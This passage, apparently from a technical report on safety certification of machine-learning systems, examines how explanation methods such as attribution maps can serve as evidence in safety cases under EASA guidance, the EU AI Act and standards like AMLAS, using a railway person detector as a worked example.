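Aviation has the most detailed guidance on explanation. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works with them in a team. It applies to models trained before approval and then frozen, and excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

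The paper isn't binding, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA may refer to it in the documents that settle certification questions for a particular project, so an applicant who ignores it would need a good alternative.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates the needs of pilots and controllers, who use the system, from those of developers, authorities, maintenance staff and investigators. Nine of its objectives concern the second group. A pilot on final approach may have a second or two to take in a warning, whereas an investigator can study an image for weeks.

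| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence in the output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the performance limits |
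| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its limits |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve them |

Only the first three objectives deal with explanation methods. EXP-04 to EXP-07 describe the work of a supervisor, and the last two concern records. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy most of the objectives with confidence scores, monitors and a recorder, without ever explaining why the network gave a particular output.

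For EXP-03, EASA mentions methods for explaining convolutional networks from its earlier work with Daedalean. Some explain the model as a whole, such as pictures of what its filters respond to and searches for the inputs that activate them most. Others explain a single output, such as saliency maps and local approximations like LIME. EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research. It sets no limit for any of the methods and doesn't specify how an applicant should show that a saliency map is correct.

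### The three goals under EXP-02

According to EASA, explanations should support at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of residual bias, and the absence of unintended behaviours. Explanations serve some of these goals better than others.

They can support the first reasonably well for individual images. An attribution map suggests which part of the input mattered, and covering that part tests whether it did. They can also detect bias, as SpRAy did with the borders of the aeroplane pictures.

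The third goal is that the network has no unintended behaviour. If reviewers find none in 300 attribution maps, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 percent on its rate in similar images, provided they never overlook it. If they recognise it only half the time, the bound doubles to about 2 percent. If the maps can't show it at all, as with a dependence on yellow jackets, there is no bound. A formal proof can show that there is no unintended behaviour, but current tools can do so only for small networks and narrow ranges of change. Applicants can therefore use explanations to find unintended behaviour and remove it, but they need other evidence that none remains.

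### Learning assurance first

EASA regards learning assurance, with its W-shaped process, as a prerequisite for explainability. It considers explainability "impractical" without confidence in a model's performance and intended behaviour. A developer therefore cannot use heat maps to make up for poor test data.

EASA expects explanation methods both to support learning assurance and to depend on it, which is possible because the two can apply at different times. Developers can use explanation maps on an early, unreliable network to find a shortcut it has learned and repair the data, since the next test will show if the diagnosis was wrong. Before presenting a map as evidence about the finished network, they need good data, separate test sets and a known miss rate. If a detector misses a third of all people, a map may explain its errors correctly, but that doesn't make the detector acceptable.

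EASA concedes that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex network sufficiently transparent. It doesn't claim that explanation methods can fully make up for this. EASA applies the objectives in proportion to how critical the system is.

### Records for different users

EXP-09 is the most concrete of the objectives. The paper distinguishes recordings that help the operator monitor safety, recordings that help the manufacturer find drift or unexpected behaviour, and recordings for official accident investigations. One recorder may serve all three purposes.

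Recording should start no later than the system does and continue until the system stops operating. Data recorded for monitoring should be enough to determine when a deviation occurred and how severe it was, reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and follow trends over longer periods. To support accident investigation, an airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that retains data without power, and investigators need tools to make the data readable.

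The railway recorder described earlier would meet some of these expectations. It keeps two minutes of images and saves them after an emergency stop, which is enough to reconstruct most encounters. It otherwise overwrites the images, so detecting that the camera's view had darkened over six months would require the anomaly scores, which the train keeps in full.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the notice is a step from exploratory guidance towards regulation, and explainability is part of the framework.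 A second notice is to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task list the regulations it may affect, including those on air traffic control, aircrew, aerodromes and air taxis.

Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the part of the ethics assessment on people's interaction with AI moving to the explainability objectives, and overreliance on AI moving to human factors. Applicants would then address both in the design of the system and its displays, where engineers can test them.

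EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes a wider scope that includes reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 AI, where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. If nobody is on board to read a display, explanations during operation are much less useful, and explanations for developers, authorities and investigators become more important. In Issue 2, EASA already expected all three levels to need explanations for these groups. Symbolic AI may be easier to explain because engineers can often read the rules, but a system with 50,000 rules could be almost as hard to follow as a neural network.

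In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes explainability more broadly than Issue 2 defines it. The description includes the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level suited to the context. Much of this information could be in a manual or a data card. The paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. The questions about the human role cover explanations, along with alerts, override and training. The questions about AI assurance cover datasets, performance, generalisation and robustness, but not explanations. The list is only a starting point for discussion, but it suggests that EASA relies mainly on evidence other than explanations for the safety of the model itself.

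### ED-324/ARP6983 and the FAA

Two industry committees, EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe and SAE G-34 in the United States, are writing a joint process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard was in preparation when EASA published Issue 2, and EASA planned to complete its own means of compliance as the standard progressed. The standard would become important for applicants once authorities accept it, as they accept DO-178C for conventional software.

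The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. The agency favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on industry standards where possible. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. It also warns against describing AI in human terms, because responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a means of compliance. A manufacturer seeking approval in both Europe and the US can use EASA's nine objectives to organise its work, but can't assume that the FAA will accept the result.

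### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the only binding text discussed here. Four of its articles on high-risk systems relate to explanation.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market. This documentation includes the system's general logic, main design choices, the origin and characteristics of the training data, labelling procedures and test results. A data card like the one for the railway images could supply several of these items.

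Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe, where applicable, the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" matter for a detector that operates a brake, because no one interprets its bounding boxes before the train responds. Clear instructions on the ODD, the known weaknesses and the meaning of each alarm would probably be more useful to the railway than a heat map.

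Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but such tools can work against the article's purpose. In the caption experiment with attribution maps, people were about as confident in their wrong judgements as in their right ones.

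Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions, but the article gives no numerical values. None of the four articles names an explanation method.

Developers would normally look to harmonised standards for such details. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that these standards are difficult to write because mature, shared methods are still emerging and AI is often one component of a larger system. Both difficulties apply to explanation. Standards writers can't sensibly set a limit for a faithfulness metric while different metrics rank the same explainers differently.

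### Trains, cars and aircraft under the Act

How the Act applies to a product depends on which of the two sections of Annex I lists the EU law covering it. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply directly. The 2024 text puts railways, motor vehicles and civil aviation in Section B. For these, most of the Act, including Articles 11 and 13 to 15, doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Act amends the sectoral laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws on AI safety components.

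Article 108 does this for aviation by amending the basic aviation regulation, and NPA 2025-07 is part of the response. A similar article amends the directive on railway interoperability. The manufacturer of the invented detector therefore can't rely on Article 13 alone to find out what it must explain. It has to follow the railway rules, which may later contain an equivalent.

The dates have also changed. The European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, which led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, now have to meet the requirements from 2 December 2027. Systems in Section A products have to meet them from 2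 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

Both new dates are still ahead, but a train or aircraft can take longer to develop than the time remaining. Developers who start recording data now without noting its origin, labels and conditions may be unable to reconstruct these details when an authority asks to see them.

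### The texts compared

| Text | Status | What it covers on explanation | Method or acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published technical report, informative | Documented evaluation of explainability; limits of middle-layer evidence | Examples such as RISE and heat maps; no threshold |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Planned requirements for AI and functional safety | Not final |
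| ISO 21448 | Published standard, voluntary | Performance limits; machine learning in an informative annex | No threshold for explanations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification, voluntary | Evidence for a safety argument | Neither in its stated scope |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published guidance, not binding | EXP-01 to EXP-09 | Illustrative methods for image networks; no threshold |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Explainability within a framework for trustworthy AI | Not final |
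| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Extension to further techniques and Level 3 | Not final |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | In preparation in March 2024 | Process for aviation products with machine learning | Not final at that date |
| FAA roadmap | Published plan, not binding | General principles of AI assurance | Neither |
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 13–15 | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028, and reach trains, cars and aircraft through sectoral law | Documentation, interpretable output, oversight and accuracy | Neither |

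## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

None of these texts sets a limit that an explanation has to meet, so developers who want to use an explanation as evidence have to justify it in the safety case. The assessor then decides whether the justification is sound.

### From heat maps to a claim

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

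Suppose the railway developers claim that their detector finds people on the track, and their evidence is 300 attribution maps with nearly all the colour on the person. The argument then needs four steps:

1. The maps match what the network computes. This fails if the explainer ignores the network's weights.
2. The reviewers read the maps correctly. This fails if they overlook a strip of colour along the platform edge.
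3. The 300 images represent those in service. This fails if the developers recorded them all in summer.
4. A network that uses the pixels on a person will find people. This fails if it responds to yellow jackets.

The maps support none of these steps, so each one needs separate evidence. If the developers instead submit 450 test encounters without a miss, they need only the third step and correct labels, so fewer parts of their argument could be wrong.

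Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises. Claims are called goals, and engineers divide each goal into smaller ones until they can attach evidence. Other symbols record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for each division. Goals that still lack support carry a mark, so an assessor can quickly find the gaps that the developers have admitted, but the diagram doesn't show gaps that nobody has noticed.

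### A pattern for interpretability

A safety-argument pattern is an argument with blanks that developers fill in for their own system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing one where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, 2020) presents an early pattern for learned components. According to Lee and colleagues, the pattern covers data quality, training and monitoring in operation.

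Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, deal specifically with explanations. Their top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support it:

- The method is right. It provides the type of explanation that people need, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
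- The format is right. The audience can understand the explanation and use it.

For the railway detector, the purpose might be to help accident investigators find out why the detector missed someone. The method could be D-RISE, applied to a restored copy of the detector in a laboratory after the incident. The format could be a heat map beside the original image, because a map drawn over a person 36 pixels tall would hide them.

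Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system that diagnoses eye disease with two networks. The first turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and the second derives a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians also start by identifying tissues, so they can follow the system's overall logic. Ward and Habli consider this two-step explanation faithful by definition because it is the system's own structure, although neither network is interpretable by itself.

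The second network does receive only the tissue map, but it might use the map in ways that no clinician would, for example by responding to tiny irregularities where two tissues meet. Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness when their scores carry hidden information. The claim of faithfulness therefore covers the route from scan to diagnosis, but not the reasons for a particular diagnosis.

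The pattern also doesn't show that an interpretable system is safe. Its top claim could be true of a detector that misses a third of all people, if investigators fully understood why it misses them. Ward and Habli recommend first asking why a project needs interpretability, and the safety case has to contain the answer. They did not test whether practitioners find the pattern usable, leaving that to later work.

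### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader method from the University of York. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, developers produce evidence and use it to fill in an argument pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and lists 34 pieces of evidence.

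The second stage turns a requirement on the system into one on the model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to locate pedestrians correctly when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The model therefore must not draw a box more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box around the whole pedestrian. If the railway developers copied this rule, a box around a standing person at 200 metres could be 39 pixels tall instead of 36. A person lying down is 8 pixels tall, so a box even one pixel too tall would break the rule. The developers would have to set a different tolerance for small objects and justify it.

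Explanations have only a minor role in AMLAS. Developers must verify each safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both, and may add other approaches if they justify them. An advisory note on interpretability suggests that experts may need to evaluate explanations, for instance by looking at the tissue maps without the diagnoses to see whether the maps are clear enough.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. A heat map alone can't show that a detector meets such a requirement. But it can explain a development decision, such as why the team recorded more people on open track, and AMLAS has a place for such explanations in the model development log.

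### AI-FSM and explanations over the lifecycle

Functional safety management (FSM) is the systematic process for developing safety-critical systems. *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, HiPEAC's announcement of a webinar by two Ikerlan engineers, describes how FSM conflicts with the way developers build learned systems. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that developers use alongside their existing process. It starts from the V-model and adds the phases and technical steps that AI requires.

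Explanations can support different parts of such a lifecycle. Ward and Habli recommend issuing several versions of the safety argument as development proceeds, and identify what people need to understand at each stage. The last two columns of the table apply these stages to the railway detector.

| Stage | What people need to understand | Explanation output | Use in the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
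| Data management | Weaknesses in the data | Coverage counts, prototypes and criticisms, suspect labels | Lists known gaps and how the developers closed them |
| Model learning | How to improve the design | Clusters of failures, influence scores | Gives reasons for changes to the data or model |
| Verification | Weaknesses in the model | Attribution maps and concept scores | Identifies dependences to test |
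| Deployment | Individual outputs | D-RISE maps made after an incident | Shows that investigators can analyse a miss |

Anyone can check a data explainer's report more directly than a report about what a network responds to. For example, if a data explainer reports that the dataset contains no one lying down in heavy rain, anyone can check by looking at the relevant images and labels.

### An example from intensive care

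*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* contains a worked GSN argument for a network that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may force doctors to reinsert it urgently, and removing it too late exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction be timely. Explanations serve as evidence at three points in the argument.

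The first is the choice of training data. The researchers weren't sure whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and chose a test patient for whom the two networks made different predictions. Of the 15 training examples that most harmed the prediction for this patient, three came from patients who had needed the tube again, so the researchers left that group out. This is weak evidence, because it concerns a single test patient, and three out of 15 is notable only if the group makes up much less than a fifth of the training data.

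The second point is whether the network relies on medically sensible factors. The researchers used DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Averaged over the dataset, the most important features were the patient's sedation level, the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's mode. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking. The argument also includes a claim that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice. Including this claim is good practice, but the support for it is theoretical, with no test of whether DeepLIFT's explanations are faithful to this network. Averaging over the dataset can also hide a strong effect in a small group of patients.

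The third point is robustness. A program searched for changes to one patient's data that would reverse the prediction, and the smallest change it found altered five of the 25 features. Five changes are therefore enough, but a different combination of two or three might also reverse the prediction. Ruling that out would require an exhaustive search or a formal proof. The study nonetheless treats five as the minimum and as a sign of robustness for this patient.

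The diagram marks the robustness claim as unfinished because one patient can't represent all patients. The study concludes that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety, and that its own evidence is not enough to justify using the network on patients. Its main contribution is to attach each explanation to a specific claim, so that readers can see how strong the support is.

### A branch for the railway detector

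The railway developers could use the following branch for the platform edge. The limit of 0.7 percent comes from the risk reduction factor of 150.

| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The detector misses at most 0.7 percent of people on the track within the ODD | The three claims below |
| Normal conditions | It meets the limit in the expected mix of conditions | 450 new encounters without a miss |
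| No platform edge | It meets the same limit when no platform edge is visible | 450 encounters with the edge painted over, without a miss |
| Search for other causes | Reviewers looked for other dependences on the background, and the developers tested every one they reported | 300 D-RISE maps, the reviewers' notes and the test results |
| Context | One version of the detector and of the ODD | Checksums and data card |
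| Assumption | Painted images are a fair substitute for open track | Comparison with a smaller set of real recordings |

The claim about other causes is only that the developers searched for them and followed up the results, which an assessor can verify from the records. A claim that the detector has no other shortcuts would need much stronger evidence.

An assessor can judge the maps' contribution by imagining the branch without them. Both miss rates would still hold, and the assessor would only have less reason to believe that the platform edge was the most important dependence to test. If the developers kept the maps but removed the miss rates, nothing would support the limit of 0.7 percent.

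The maps take little time compared with the encounters. A computer produces one in 70 seconds, or 300 in about six hours, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each needs another five hours.

### What 300 clean maps prove

Suppose the reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen maps and find no shortcut. By the 3/n rule, the developers can state with 95 percent confidence that shortcuts affect at most about 1 percent of images.

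But reviewers miss some shortcuts. If they catch only 60 percent, a limit of 1 percent on the shortcuts they would notice becomes a limit of 1/0.6, or about 1.7 percent, on all shortcuts. The catch rate also has to be estimated, for example by planting shortcuts in other maps. If the developers planted shortcuts in 50 maps and the reviewers found 30, the true catch rate could be slightly below 50 percent, which would raise the limit to just over 2 percent.

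The way the developers draw the sample also affects the limit. The 40,000 railway images come from about 330 encounters, so 300 images drawn at random would cover only about 200 encounters. If a shortcut affects whole encounters, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5 percent, with perfect reviewers and 2.5 percent with a 60 percent catch rate. Taking one image from each of 300 encounters avoids this loss of coverage.

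### Why the result doesn't convert into an integrity level

IEC 61508 expresses integrity levels in two units. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, it limits the probability that the function fails each time it is needed, which corresponds to the risk reduction factors used so far. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. For these functions, SIL 2 means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 to 10 million hours.

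An image in which the detector relies on a shortcut isn't a dangerous failure, since the detector may still draw the right box. Comparing the rate of such images with the upper limit for SIL 2 is therefore meaningless, even though the rate of 360 an hour (1 percent of the 36,000 images the camera takes each hour) is 360 million times that limit.

To get from one figure to the other, the developers would need to know how often the train meets someone on the track, and how often relying on a shortcut makes the detector miss that person until it is too late to brake. Suppose the train meets one person every 100 hours, and the detector relies on a shortcut in 1 percent of these encounters. If the shortcut causes a fatal delay in 1 percent of those cases, the rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ an hour, right at the limit for SIL 2. If it causes one in half of them, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour,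 which is too high even for SIL 1, although the maps are the same.

Even a correct conversion would cover only misses caused by shortcuts. The detector can also miss people because they are small, blurred or partly hidden. According to Fresz and colleagues' summary, IEC 61508 requires numerical limits for random faults, but methods for avoiding systematic ones. A shortcut is a systematic fault, so an assessor would want to know how the developers searched for shortcuts and what they did about them.

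### Qualifying the explanation tool

Engineers qualify a tool by showing that it is dependable enough for the way they use it. This matters for verification tools because a faulty one can hide a defect. In IEC 61508, class T2 covers tools that can fail to reveal an error but can't introduce one, and class T3 covers tools whose output can become part of the final program. A program that draws heat maps for reviewers fits T2. One that selects images for retraining influences the network's weights, so an assessor could reasonably treat it as T3.

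EASA's September 2026 conference paper proposes that aviation organisations may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if people fully and independently verify its output. Organisations that rely on the output in a safety-related activity without this verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention explanation tools, but a limb classifier or a sparse autoencoder is clearly AI-based. RISE might fall under the rules for ordinary software tools because it contains no learned component.

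Under EASA's test, whether an explanation tool needs qualification can depend on what it finds. If a map suggests that the detector depends on the platform edge, the developers can paint over the edge and measure the effect. An unqualified tool may be enough here because the measurement verifies the finding. But if 300 maps suggest that there is no shortcut, the developers have nothing specific to test. Using this result in the safety case means relying on the tool, so the tool needs qualification.

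Part of that work is ordinary software testing. For the function x₁²x₂, a program for Integrated Gradients should return attributions of 4/3 and 2/3 at the input (1, 2) with a baseline of zero. The developers should also check that the tool prepares images exactly as the train does. For example, if it swaps the red and blue channels, yellow jackets turn light blue, and the maps explain outputs that the detector would never produce in service.

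These tests show that the program follows the formula, but they can't show that the formula exposes shortcuts. Testing with planted shortcuts is better for that, but the developers then have to argue that real shortcuts resemble the planted ones, and this argument is the weakest part of any such qualification.

Responsibility for a wrong explanation is also unsettled. Fresz and colleagues note that a manufacturer could in good faith submit false evidence from an explanation method. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers must examine how the manufacturer produced them and acquire the expertise to do so.

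### What 15 experts said

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people between January and March 2024 about explanation methods in development and certification. All came from or lived permanently in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers recruited them through their professional networks and required current projects or publications on explanation or AI certification. They rated each person's expertise in both fields from 0 to 4. Everyone scored at least 2 in each, but only one person scored 4 in both. Two researchers developed the categories for the analysis from the transcripts.

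The experts reported that explanations had helped them find errors in models, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand data better. They also described projects that failed because the intended users didn't understand the explanations, specialists had no time to study them, or nobody could verify the correlations that the methods found. Some methods gave different results when repeated. In most companies, explanation was not yet part of the normal development process, partly because clients saw too little value in it to pay for it.

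The experts fell into two main groups on certification. One expected explanations to have little influence, either because performance limits and other rules are already sufficient or because explanations of complex systems can't be robust and complete enough. The other, which included many who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations help to find them. Even this group regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside tests, formal verification and human inspectors.

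The experts wanted clear requirements, such as specific metrics, but almost all of them doubted that explainability can be truly measured. A standards committee could hardly satisfy both views, but it could require developers to document what they looked for and how they tested their findings, without having to measure explainability.

One interviewee recommended writing down the assumptions behind tests, such as the assumption that a system that succeeds on one input will succeed on similar ones. Another suggested judging AI by whether it reduces injuries overall. Certification would then resemble a medical trial, comparing trains that have the detector with trains that don't.

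The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure how often explanations helped find faults or misled assessors. The participants knew the researchers or moved in the same circles. Fresz and colleagues withheld the participants' industries to protect their identities, so a reader can't tell whether any of them had worked on railways. Because the opinions converged, the researchers expect that more interviews with similar experts would add nothing. That is plausible, but assessors from other countries, or those who have never worked with explanations, might hold different opinions.

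### Whether tests are enough

A 2021 white paper by Delseny and colleagues, whose contributors included engineers from Airbus, Renault, SNCF and Thales, listed how far certification needs explainability as an open question. The most sceptical answer is that it needs none, because a safety requirement limits how many people the detector may miss, and a test measures how many it misses. The train's brake responds to the detector's boxes regardless of why the detector drew them. Explanations also add a second uncertain procedure, and a convincing picture may persuade an assessor to accept a detector that should be rejected on its test results.

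This argument is strong when developers have enough representative tests, but they often don't. Testing also can't practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour takes 3 million hours without one, or about 340 years for a single train. Developers can improve a bad test, but they first have to notice what it lacks, and an explanation is one way to do that.

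### Explanations as one small piece of evidence

A numerical example illustrates the middle position, which is found in the York healthcare study and held by many of the interviewees. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the detector has a serious background shortcut. Suppose also that a review of maps would expose such a shortcut 60 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the review finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9 percent. Roughly halving the probability is worth about eleven hours of computing and reading, but 9 percent is still far too high to accept without other evidence.

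People may give the review too much weight. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) support using explanations in certification because they allow people to audit automated systems. They also warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and call for rigorous validation. If the maps can't show the shortcut, the probability stays at 20 percent, even if the assessor feels reassured.

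### Using interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers of high-stakes systems should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. As the York study reports, she holds that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, developers could use the explanation and discard the model. With an interpretable model, the assessor reads the actual rule and doesn't need to check whether a separate explanation matches the model. Delseny and colleagues similarly say that a sufficiently complete causal account of a neural network could well replace the network.

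An incomplete explanation can still be true. The statement "the detector misses this person when the platform edge is hidden" describes only one thing the detector does, but it may be all an engineer needs to know.

The practical objection is that readable models can be less accurate. In the home-equity competition, two short rules came within about two percentage points of the best model. In the ventilator study, the deep network ranked a randomly chosen pair of cases correctly about 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for logistic regression, the best of the directly readable models, which made more than twice as many ranking errors as the network. The gap is usually larger for camera images, because no short rule about pixels describes a person. Rudin's advice fits the rest of the railway system better. Engineers can keep the braking rule, the speed limits and the plausibility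 checks readable, and use a network only to draw the boxes.

### Specifying and verifying formally

Landgrebe has a different objection to explanations. According to Fresz and colleagues, he argues that the field has moved away from its original aim of providing an objective understanding of models. He proposes "certified AI" instead, in which developers specify what a system has to do, then build and test it against that specification, using formal logic and an ontology (a precise description of the things in a domain and how they relate). This is close to how certification already works. A specification defines what counts as a failure, and a proof covers every input in its range without relying on a reviewer's judgment. Several interviewees likewise expected formal verification of specific properties to matter more for certification than explanations.

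The approach works well where engineers can state the requirement exactly. The inputs of a collision avoidance network are quantities such as distance and speed, so a property like "never advise a turn towards a nearby aircraft" has a precise meaning. Requirements for images are harder to state exactly. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a proof of robustness against pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little evidence of how a network will behave in rain. For the railway system, engineers can prove that the software orders the emergency brake whenever three successive boxes overlap the track, but the proof covers only what happens after the network has drawn the boxes.
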